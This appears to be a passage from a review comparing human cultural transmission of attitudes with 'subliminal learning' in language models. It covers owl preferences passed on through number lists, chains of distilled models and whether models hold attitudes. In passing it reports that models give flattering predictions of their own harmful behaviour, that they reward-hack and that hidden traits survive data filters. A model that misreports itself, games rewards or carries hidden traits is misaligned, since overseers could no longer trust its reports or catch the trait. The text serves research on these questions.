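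A model's description of itself may also be right for the wrong reason. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, asked 12 models to predict their own behaviour in nine sets of tests, such as how often they would abandon a correct answer under pressure. They compared these predictions with other ways of guessing which situations would bring out each behaviour:

| Basis for predicting a model's behaviour | Average correlation with its actual behaviour |
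|---|---|
| Its answers about itself, from a description of the test | 0.04 |
| Its answers about itself, after seeing the exact questions | 0.24 |
| Its answers about "capable AI agents in general", after seeing the questions | 0.28 |
| Other models' answers about themselves, after seeing the questions | 0.35 |
| Other models' actual behaviour | 0.53 |

The models seem to have answered from a general idea of how AI assistants behave. Asking them about themselves mainly made the answers more flattering. When models had only a description of the test, they estimated that their own rates of harmful behaviour were about 15 percentage points lower than those of a generic AI agent.

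The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson made a similar argument about people in 1977. They said that people often explain their own behaviour using common ideas about what makes anyone act that way, so an outsider can guess the cause just as well.

These results are easier to reconcile with the successful reports if a model can describe its tendency accurately without being able to predict when it will appear. The models that described themselves as risk-seeking had just acquired one strong tendency. Blandfort and Pawar asked about finer differences between situations, which a model could get wrong even if it described its general character correctly. No experiment has yet compared the two kinds of question on the same fine-tuned models.

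Developers should therefore observe what a model does as well as ask it about itself, but observing it in a few new situations may not be enough. Blandfort and Pawar also measured the models' behaviour in newly written scenarios that resembled the tests. Their behaviour there predicted the test results poorly (an average correlation of 0.14), but much better for one set of tests in which models acted as agents and could harm the people they worked for (0.56). The safest course is to test a model in the situations that matter, including with the system prompts its users will give it.

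### Resemblance does not prove transmission

Adoption and twin studies help psychologists separate the effects of genes from those of upbringing. With language models, researchers can separate the effects of the base model from those of the data by changing one and holding the other fixed.

Such a comparison is necessary because language models resemble one another even when neither has learned from the other. In Blandfort and Pawar's tests, the best predictor of a model's behaviour was how other models behaved. For reward hacking, in which a model finds a way to score well without doing the task properly, the correlation was 0.89. A student that cheats in the same situations as its teacher may therefore have learned nothing from it. The owl experiment deals with this problem by including a control student.

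Changing the base model then tests whether the data alone can pass on a trait. In tests with several families of models, number lists mostly could not. The same seems true of scores. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* detected no transfer when it used a judge with the same preference but a different base model, although it could have missed a weak effect.

The machine results also differ from the usual picture of families, in which genes and upbringing each add something. In *It Runs in the Family*, a study of Swedish adoptees, having a parent who had run for office raised a person's own chance of running by about five percentage points, and factors before and after birth contributed equally. In the number experiments, a student model needs the teacher's data to pick up its trait, and the data pass on almost none of it unless the two models share a base. This is as if children could learn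 their parents' politics only from parents whose genes they shared. Each factor would then depend on the other, so it would make little sense to ask what percentage of the resemblance came from each.

Changing the base model could also help identify what carries a trait in the training data. Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, discuss a proposal that models differ more in how they represent number sequences than in how they process ordinary language. If so, a trait that survives a change of base model probably travelled in the meaning or tone of the text, while one that disappears probably depended on features specific to one model. This is plausible, but researchers have not yet tested the method on data where they did not already know what carried the trait.

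### Small biases over many steps

Griffiths and Kalish's theorem predicts that a chain of learners drifts towards their shared prior, which can be tested on language models. The first experiments on subliminal learning stopped after one student. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) suggested testing whether a trait survives repeated distillation, and Vo and colleagues tested this over ten generations.

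Researchers fine-tuned three copies of Qwen2.5-7B on 90 examples each, all of which named owls. Each of these teachers received 30,000 requests to continue a number sequence, and a filter kept only the answers made up of digits and punctuation. A fresh copy of Qwen learned from each teacher's answers, then wrote the numbers for the next fresh copy, and so on. They asked every generation, in various ways, to choose an animal. The original teachers named owls in every answer, the first students in 56 per cent and the tenth in 21 per cent. Qwen without fine-tuning named owls in none of its 300 answers.

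In line with the theory, the owl chains drift back towards the starting point of each new copy, which has almost no inclination towards owls. The speed of this drift fits the theory less well. In the earlier example of biased and neutral people, the distance from the long-run share shrinks by the same proportion at every step, but in the owl chains the loss slowed from about 14 per cent per generation at first to about 7 per cent later. Ten generations are too few to show whether the preference would eventually disappear or settle at a low level.

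The chains were also atypical. Vo and colleagues chose two of the three teachers because so many of those teachers' answers passed the filter. A fourth teacher answered mostly in words, which left little for its student to train on, and its chain lost the preference.

A trait can also persist without showing in a model's answers. When the researchers removed Qwen's usual system prompt, the tenth-generation students named owls in none of 180 answers, yet their activations were still shifted toward those of the original teachers. Adding a student's shift to the untrained model made it name owls 19 per cent of the time without the system prompt.

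*Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (Roe, Sanderson and colleagues, 2026) studied chains of models in which the training text openly expressed the trait. The seven traits included flattery, contempt for humanity and a superstitious faith in luck. When every generation started again from the original model, the traits mostly faded or stayed the same. In the version where the models wrote documents, a trait grew in only 12 of 270 runs. Growth also depended on small details. In one chain, the belief in luck grew when the first model learned from 24 examples but faded when it learned from 26.

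Traits grew reliably only when each model started from the previous model's weights and was trained to prefer that model's answers over the original model's. Griffiths and Kalish's result doesn't cover this case, because the learners no longer share a starting point and the training favours the newer answers. This process looks more like selection, in which a variant spreads because learners prefer it, but that comparison is only a suggestion.

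Other researchers pass text along a chain without retraining the models, as in the children's game of telephone. Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024), in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, had models rewrite 20 texts over 50 steps. For each property, such as toxicity, they fitted a line that predicted its final value from its value in the original text:

final value = intercept + slope × original value

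A slope near zero means the chain ends in much the same place wherever it starts, which is what Sperber means by an attractor. Attractors were stronger for toxicity than for length. They were also stronger when the models could write more freely instead of having to rephrase the text.

A chain of retellings may end with a different kind of text when the retellers are models rather than people. In *Lost Before Translation* (Ghafouri and Ferrara, 2026), Google's Gemini 3.0 Flash retold a news article 100 times, each time starting from the previous version. On average, about 9 of the article's 26 details survived, and most of the loss came in the first 20 retellings. Other texts began with different levels of certainty and emotion but converged on moderate confidence and muted feeling. Human retellings also become simpler, but emotional content tends to spread better among people. A theory of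 reconstruction would predict this difference if models and people bring different expectations to a text.

Some of those expectations may come from the experimenter. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) repeated an earlier study in which rumours had passed accurately along a chain of 15 models. The accuracy disappeared when the researchers removed an instruction to be accurate.

The closest numerical match with human learners concerns grammar. In *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) trained each model on text from the one before it for ten generations, starting from the same base model each time. Regular forms replaced rarer ones in a pattern that closely followed a curve from human data (*R*² = 0.94). Sentences with similar meanings also became more similar in structure at first, but this pattern later broke down unless a filter kept the passages most useful to a reader.

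Experiments have shown that chains of models converge in ways the human theories describe, but not that an attitude settles at the level of the base model's prior. To test that, researchers could measure how inclined a base model is towards several traits, start chains above and below the measured level for each trait, and check whether the chains converge on that level.

### Language models as part of human culture

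Some researchers treat these chains as part of culture. In "Machine culture" (2023), Brinkmann and colleagues argued that intelligent machines are changing all three processes of cultural evolution. *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture* (2026) summarises their view that AI systems create new variants, such as unfamiliar strategies in the board game Go, that chatbots pass ideas on to people, and that recommendation systems affect whom people learn from. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) adds a feedback loop, in which people's preferences shape models that then influence people.

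*Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (2024) argues that a population of language models can evolve culturally, because its members differ, pass on behaviour and succeed to different degrees. Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) instead compare language models with markets, bureaucracies and the printing press, which reorganise what people have produced. The owl experiments fit the first view better in one respect, since a printing press doesn't acquire a preference from the pages it prints. But the experiments don't show that a model holds an attitude the way a person does.

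*Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries* (2025) found that human populations could learn and preserve strategies a machine had discovered, if the strategies were easy to learn and teach and people could see that they worked. A preference hidden in number lists meets neither condition. It could reach people only through a student model's later writing, where it would appear as ordinary words and tone.

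## Where the comparison between people and language models breaks down

People and student models can both pick up a preference that nobody stated, but they differ in ways that limit what the human evidence can explain about language models. A boy who sees his father scowl at a neighbour learns something about the neighbour, or at least about what his father thinks of her, whereas someone who reads number lists from a teacher model with a preference for owls learns nothing about owls.

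### Other people can read a scowl

The television experiments seem to weaken this contrast, because viewers could not say which race the silent clips favoured. If people can find neither the bias in the clips nor the preference for owls in the numbers, the two cases may be alike.

People could interpret each smile or cold stare on its own, so averaging their ratings of many scenes revealed the bias. The same method would not reveal a model's preference for owls from its number lists, because a list such as 347, 982 gives readers no impression of owls to average.

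The lists of numbers contain information about the teacher's favourite animal, since Hu and colleagues recovered it by testing which prompts best predicted the numbers. But they needed the base model to do this. A scowl means much the same to most people, whereas the link between owls and certain numbers seems to hold mainly inside one model.

Ordinary text falls between these cases. Feng and colleagues report that even after a judge model had filtered a teacher's answers, later research found subtle traces of the teacher's preference, which people and judge models could often identify by reading the text. The comparison with tone of voice is much closer here.

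### Two meanings of "subliminal"

In psychology, a subliminal stimulus is below the threshold of awareness. The faces flashed on screen in one of the television experiments were subliminal, but anyone could have recognised them if they had stayed there for a second. They were also used only to test viewers' attitudes. Viewers clearly saw the clips that changed those attitudes.

In psychology, "subliminal" describes a perceiver who is unaware of a stimulus. "Subliminal learning" in language models involves no such threshold of awareness, since training uses every number in the data, and the term describes the data itself. The owl experiments therefore don't show that flashed images can influence people, and doubts about subliminal advertising don't count against them.

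### A shared base model is different from a shared group

Number lists pass on traits most reliably when the teacher and student have the same base model. Blank and colleagues found no transfer of preferences for cats, dogs or tigers between Qwen and OLMo models in either direction. In four of the six tests, students named the teacher's animal less often than the untrained model did. *Beyond Owls* found the same for the skill of counting letters. A student from a different model family answered correctly 9.5 per cent of the time after training on a skilled teacher's answers, compared with 9.3 per cent for its control.

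People also have a common starting point in a looser sense, because members of a species share dispositions, like the one that seems to make monkeys quicker to fear snakes than flowers. But no two people, not even identical twins, have brains with the same connection strengths. The human genome has about three billion base pairs, far too few to specify each of the brain's roughly 100 trillion connections.

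People may also copy members of their own group more than outsiders, but group membership affects whom learners watch and trust, and its effect depends on what they believe. Montrey and Shultz created such a bias by assigning strangers to groups at random. If they had told a participant that someone belonged to the other group, the participant might have copied that person less, although neither of them had otherwise changed. A shared base model instead affects how training on the data changes the student. The student in the owl experiment had no information about who wrote its lists, and telling it that an unrelated model's numbers came from a copy of itself would not change how those numbers had been produced.

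A more serious challenge to the contrast is the weak transfer that Tang and colleagues found between small models with different bases. They also tested models that shared only their random starting weights or only their original training data. The table shows how many students favoured the teacher's animal more than every control student did, and the typical gain among those students:

| What teacher and student shared | Pythia: students above all controls | Pythia: typical gain | OLMo: students above all controls | OLMo: typical gain |
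|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same base model | 97% | 35.3 points | 86% | 9.6 points |
| Starting weights only | 47% | 6.0 points | 37% | 2.1 points |
| Training data only | 16% | 1.9 points | 48% | 3.4 points |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 points | 37% | 2.5 points |

For Pythia, "training data" means the same texts in the same order, and the other models were trained on those texts in a different order. For OLMo, it means the same collection of texts. Chance alone would rarely put more than about 6 per cent of students above all the controls, so there was some transfer in every row.

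Two people might resemble the models in the second row, which began alike and then had different experiences. That partial match helped traits pass between Pythia models but not between OLMo models. In both families, sharing the finished base model made by far the biggest difference, and people have no equivalent of a shared base model. Some models were also good teachers but poor students, or the reverse. Similarity alone cannot explain this, because two models are equally similar whichever one teaches.

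### People can refuse to learn

People can discount a demonstrator who seems incompetent or insincere, and a medical student who watches a contemptuous doctor can decide not to be like him. A student model can't do this during fine-tuning, because each training step makes it more likely to produce the teacher's numbers, regardless of who wrote them or why.

Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik (2023), in *Transmission Versus Truth, Imitation Versus Innovation*, distinguish passing on what other people think from finding out what is true. Imitation can spread an idea faithfully whether or not it is correct, while people use perception and causal reasoning to test ideas against the world. Children learn in both ways. When they copy someone, they tend to reproduce what the person meant to do and leave out mistakes and failed attempts. A language model, Yiu and colleagues argue, learns to continue existing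 text, and nothing in that training is designed to check the text against the world. They therefore compare language models to writing, print and libraries, which help people pass on knowledge, rather than to children.

One study gave children, adults and language models problems that call for an unusual tool. In one, someone has to draw a circle without a compass, using a ruler, a teapot or a stove. The ruler is the object that usually goes with a compass, but the teapot is more useful because its round base can be traced. Children aged three to seven picked the useful object 85 per cent of the time, adults 96 per cent and GPT-4 76 per cent. The gap between GPT-4 and the children was small enough that it could be due to chance. Older models did worse, although most were good at saying which objects belonged together.

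Other evidence came from a "blicket detector", a machine that lights up when certain blocks are on it. Four-year-olds worked out the rule by trying blocks on it. Language models given those children's observations as text failed to infer it.

Much of this evidence is out of date because newer models do better. In *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists*, Samiei, Yiu and colleagues (2026) gave adults and six models a similar machine under a new name, and let them choose which combinations of four objects to test. In the harder version, the machine worked only when all the right objects were on it. GPT-5 found both the objects and the rule in 22 of 24 attempts, while 34 of 51 adults did. Successful attempts took about ten or eleven tests on average for both GPT-5 and the adults. The other five models succeeded in between 1 and 15 of 24 attempts. GPT-5 dates from 2025, and stronger models have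 been released since.

Machines can also discover things that no person has shown them. *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture* gives the example of Move 37 by AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. AlphaGo estimated a one in 10,000 chance that a human would play the move, which came from training against itself. Yiu and colleagues had allowed for such discoveries, since they considered systems that learn by acting on the world closer to truth-seeking. But developers now train leading language models partly by rewarding successful solutions, so the line between language models and those systems is much less clear than it was in 2023.

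Children are also less discerning than the contrast suggests. Yiu and colleagues acknowledge that children often copy obviously pointless steps, which psychologists call overimitation, and that they start by believing most of what people tell them. Adults lose some of their advantage when they can only watch. In the harder version of Samiei and colleagues' task, 69 per cent of adults who ran their own tests identified the right objects, compared with 45 per cent of those who watched someone else's tests. Someone who picks up a bias by observation is usually also limited to watching.

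The argument no longer holds up well as a general claim about what language models can do, but it still applies to the owl experiment. A model that can investigate a machine by testing it has nothing to investigate in a list of random-looking numbers, and its training rewards it only for matching the teacher.

Context can affect what a student model learns from its training. Training GPT-4o on insecure code did not make it misbehave more widely when the users in the examples wanted the code for a security class. This looks a little like a person making allowances for someone's motives. But the model learned to write insecure code with or without this context, so the context changed how widely the training affected its behavior without letting it reject what it was taught.

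### Training aims at the teacher's exact outputs

The preschoolers in the body-language experiments watched a 30-second video twice. Amjith and colleagues trained each student model on 100,000 lists of ten numbers, correcting its predictions against all one million numbers. Children pick up attitudes without anyone correcting each small difference between their expressions and their parents'.

Cuskley, Woods and Flaherty (2024) argue in *The Limitations of Large Language Models for Understanding Human Language and Cognition* that models and people may produce similar language but learn to do so in very different ways. Children learn by interacting with others and combine sights, sounds and gestures, while models learn from text that contains far more language than a child encounters. Similar results are therefore weak evidence of a similar process.

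The amount of experience may matter less than these figures suggest. A child sees far more of her parents' behaviour than any experiment could show her. People may also learn by correcting errors, as the value-shaping rule assumes. Models don't always need so many examples, either. Tang and colleagues trained students on text the students wrote themselves, using the teacher's probabilities for each next word as a guide. A few hundred passages, each reused several times, produced about 90 per cent of the transfer that 20,000 passages did.

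But those student models received the teacher's probability for every possible next word or word fragment. A child sees only the expression her mother makes, not how likely each alternative was. The mother's behaviour may correct the child's expectations about the neighbour, but it does not push each of the child's responses towards her mother's.

These differences also make it misleading to compare percentages from the two kinds of research. In one preschool experiment, 67 per cent of children liked the favoured woman better, when guessing would have given 50 per cent. In the original owl experiments, student models named the teacher model's favourite animal more than 60 per cent of the time, compared with 12 per cent for control students. The similar percentages therefore don't mean that the two influences were about equally strong.

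Subtracting the baselines doesn't make the two figures comparable. The first is a percentage of children, each of whom chose once. The second is a percentage of answers, and researchers can collect as many of those as they like from one student model. Feng and colleagues asked each student 50 questions 20 times. Psychologists often express an effect relative to how much people differ from one another, as with Hedges' *g*. But a handful of student models that began as identical copies may differ so little that a small change in their answers would look enormous on such a scale.

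Researchers can also make the effect in language models much larger or smaller by changing how they train the student, even with the same number lists. Feng and colleagues tried several learning rates for each method and reported the one that gave the strongest preference, provided the student still wrote sensibly. That is a reasonable way to compare training methods, but psychologists can't vary a child's learning rate, repeat the study on the same child and report the strongest result. In *Beyond Owls*, students' gain in letter counting grew from 16.8 to 32.5 percentage points when the researchers changed the set-up. It is more useful to compare what strengthens or removes the effect than the size of the effect. For models, this could be a change of base model, and for people, a change in what observers believe about a demonstrator.

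### An attitude or a pattern of output

A student that answers "owl" when asked for its favourite animal may have acquired an attitude to owls or only become more likely to produce that word. Nief and colleagues note that students of cat-loving teachers also write things like "Purrfect! Cats, of course!", so more than one word has changed. But people often write about cats this way, and a model could pick up the style without acquiring an attitude to cats.

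Teachers that hate something provide a better test of whether students acquire an attitude or mainly a topic, and the results for crimson and cats were opposite. Owls were like crimson. Amjith and colleagues found that students of owl-loving teachers named owls as their favourite animal 9 per cent of the time, while students of owl-hating teachers never did. The image generator results were further evidence that students acquired cats mainly as a topic. When students of cat-loving teachers interpreted the prompts, cats became 16.5 percentage points more common in pictures of a loved animal and 25.2 points more common in pictures of a *hated* one.

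Philosophers disagree about whether any language model has attitudes. According to interpretationism, a system has beliefs and desires if we can predict its behaviour well enough by assuming that it has them and is rational. On this view, it doesn't matter whether the system is made of neurons or computer chips, or whether it feels anything.

Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, use interpretationism to challenge Gopnik's comparison with libraries and printing presses. A printed page can refer to Shakespeare because a writer referred to him first. But when they asked GPT-4 to describe a historical figure under an invented name, it wrote about "Marion Starlight", who was clearly the French revolutionary Robespierre. Probably nobody had used that name for him, so the model could not have copied the reference. The simplest explanation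 is that it intended the name to stand for him. Lederman and Mahowald accept that readers might supply the meaning instead, and offer the example as evidence only to people who find interpretationism at least plausible.

Other researchers have tested how well such explanations predict what models do. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) gave models 500 cases in each of three areas, including whether to test a patient for kidney disease, and asked 16 questions about each case, some about probabilities and others about decisions. For the most capable models, a single number representing the model's degree of belief predicted answers to held-back questions. In *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026), 20 models chose between tasks and then had to start on the one they picked. They tended to choose the shorter version of a task more often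 when the task was tedious than when it was creative, and more capable models had more consistent preferences.

A sceptic can reply that these preferences depend too much on the situation to belong to the model. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) asked five models to make the same choices while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, or with no writing task. Changing the task altered the models' rankings of countries much more than rewording the question did. It also changed the rates at which they traded one outcome against another, such as lives in different regions, typically by a factor of about 2.5. But their broad priorities stayed much the same.

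Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) argue in *Deflating Deflationism* that inconsistency alone does not show that a model lacks a mental state. People make predictable mistakes too, and a model's failure may have another cause. For example, it may miscount the letters in "strawberry" because it receives the word in fragments. Grzankowski and colleagues think it can be reasonable to attribute beliefs and desires to models, but urge much more caution about consciousness. Evidence from children supports their point about inconsistency. Children who favoured their own racial group when rating photographs were no more likely to favour it when giving out erasers, yet few psychologists would conclude that children have no attitudes.

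Implicit measures might show whether a person has implicit attitudes separate from their explicit ones, but they cannot show this for a language model. *Do Large Language Models Walk Their Talk?* (2025) adapted the Implicit Association Test for 24 models by having them sort words into categories. Because models have no genuine reaction times, the study measured which category they chose, and it says the scores should be treated as explicit associations between words. *Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal* (2026) compares people's and models' views of a Dutch urban way of speaking. It also cautions that different results on direct and indirect tasks need not mean that a model has separate explicit and implicit attitudes.

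Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, look instead for internal representations and dispositions to act. The steering-vector experiments give some evidence of internal representations in students trained on number lists, since removing the change in their activations removed much of the trait. There is less evidence of dispositions to act, because in most tests researchers only ask students what they like or count how often they mention it. Researchers could instead let students choose, in several settings, between tasks about a colour their teacher loves or hates, such as crimson, and tasks about something else. If a student of a crimson-loving teacher kept choosing crimson, and a student of a crimson-hating teacher kept avoiding it, they would have something much closer to an attitude than a favourite word is.
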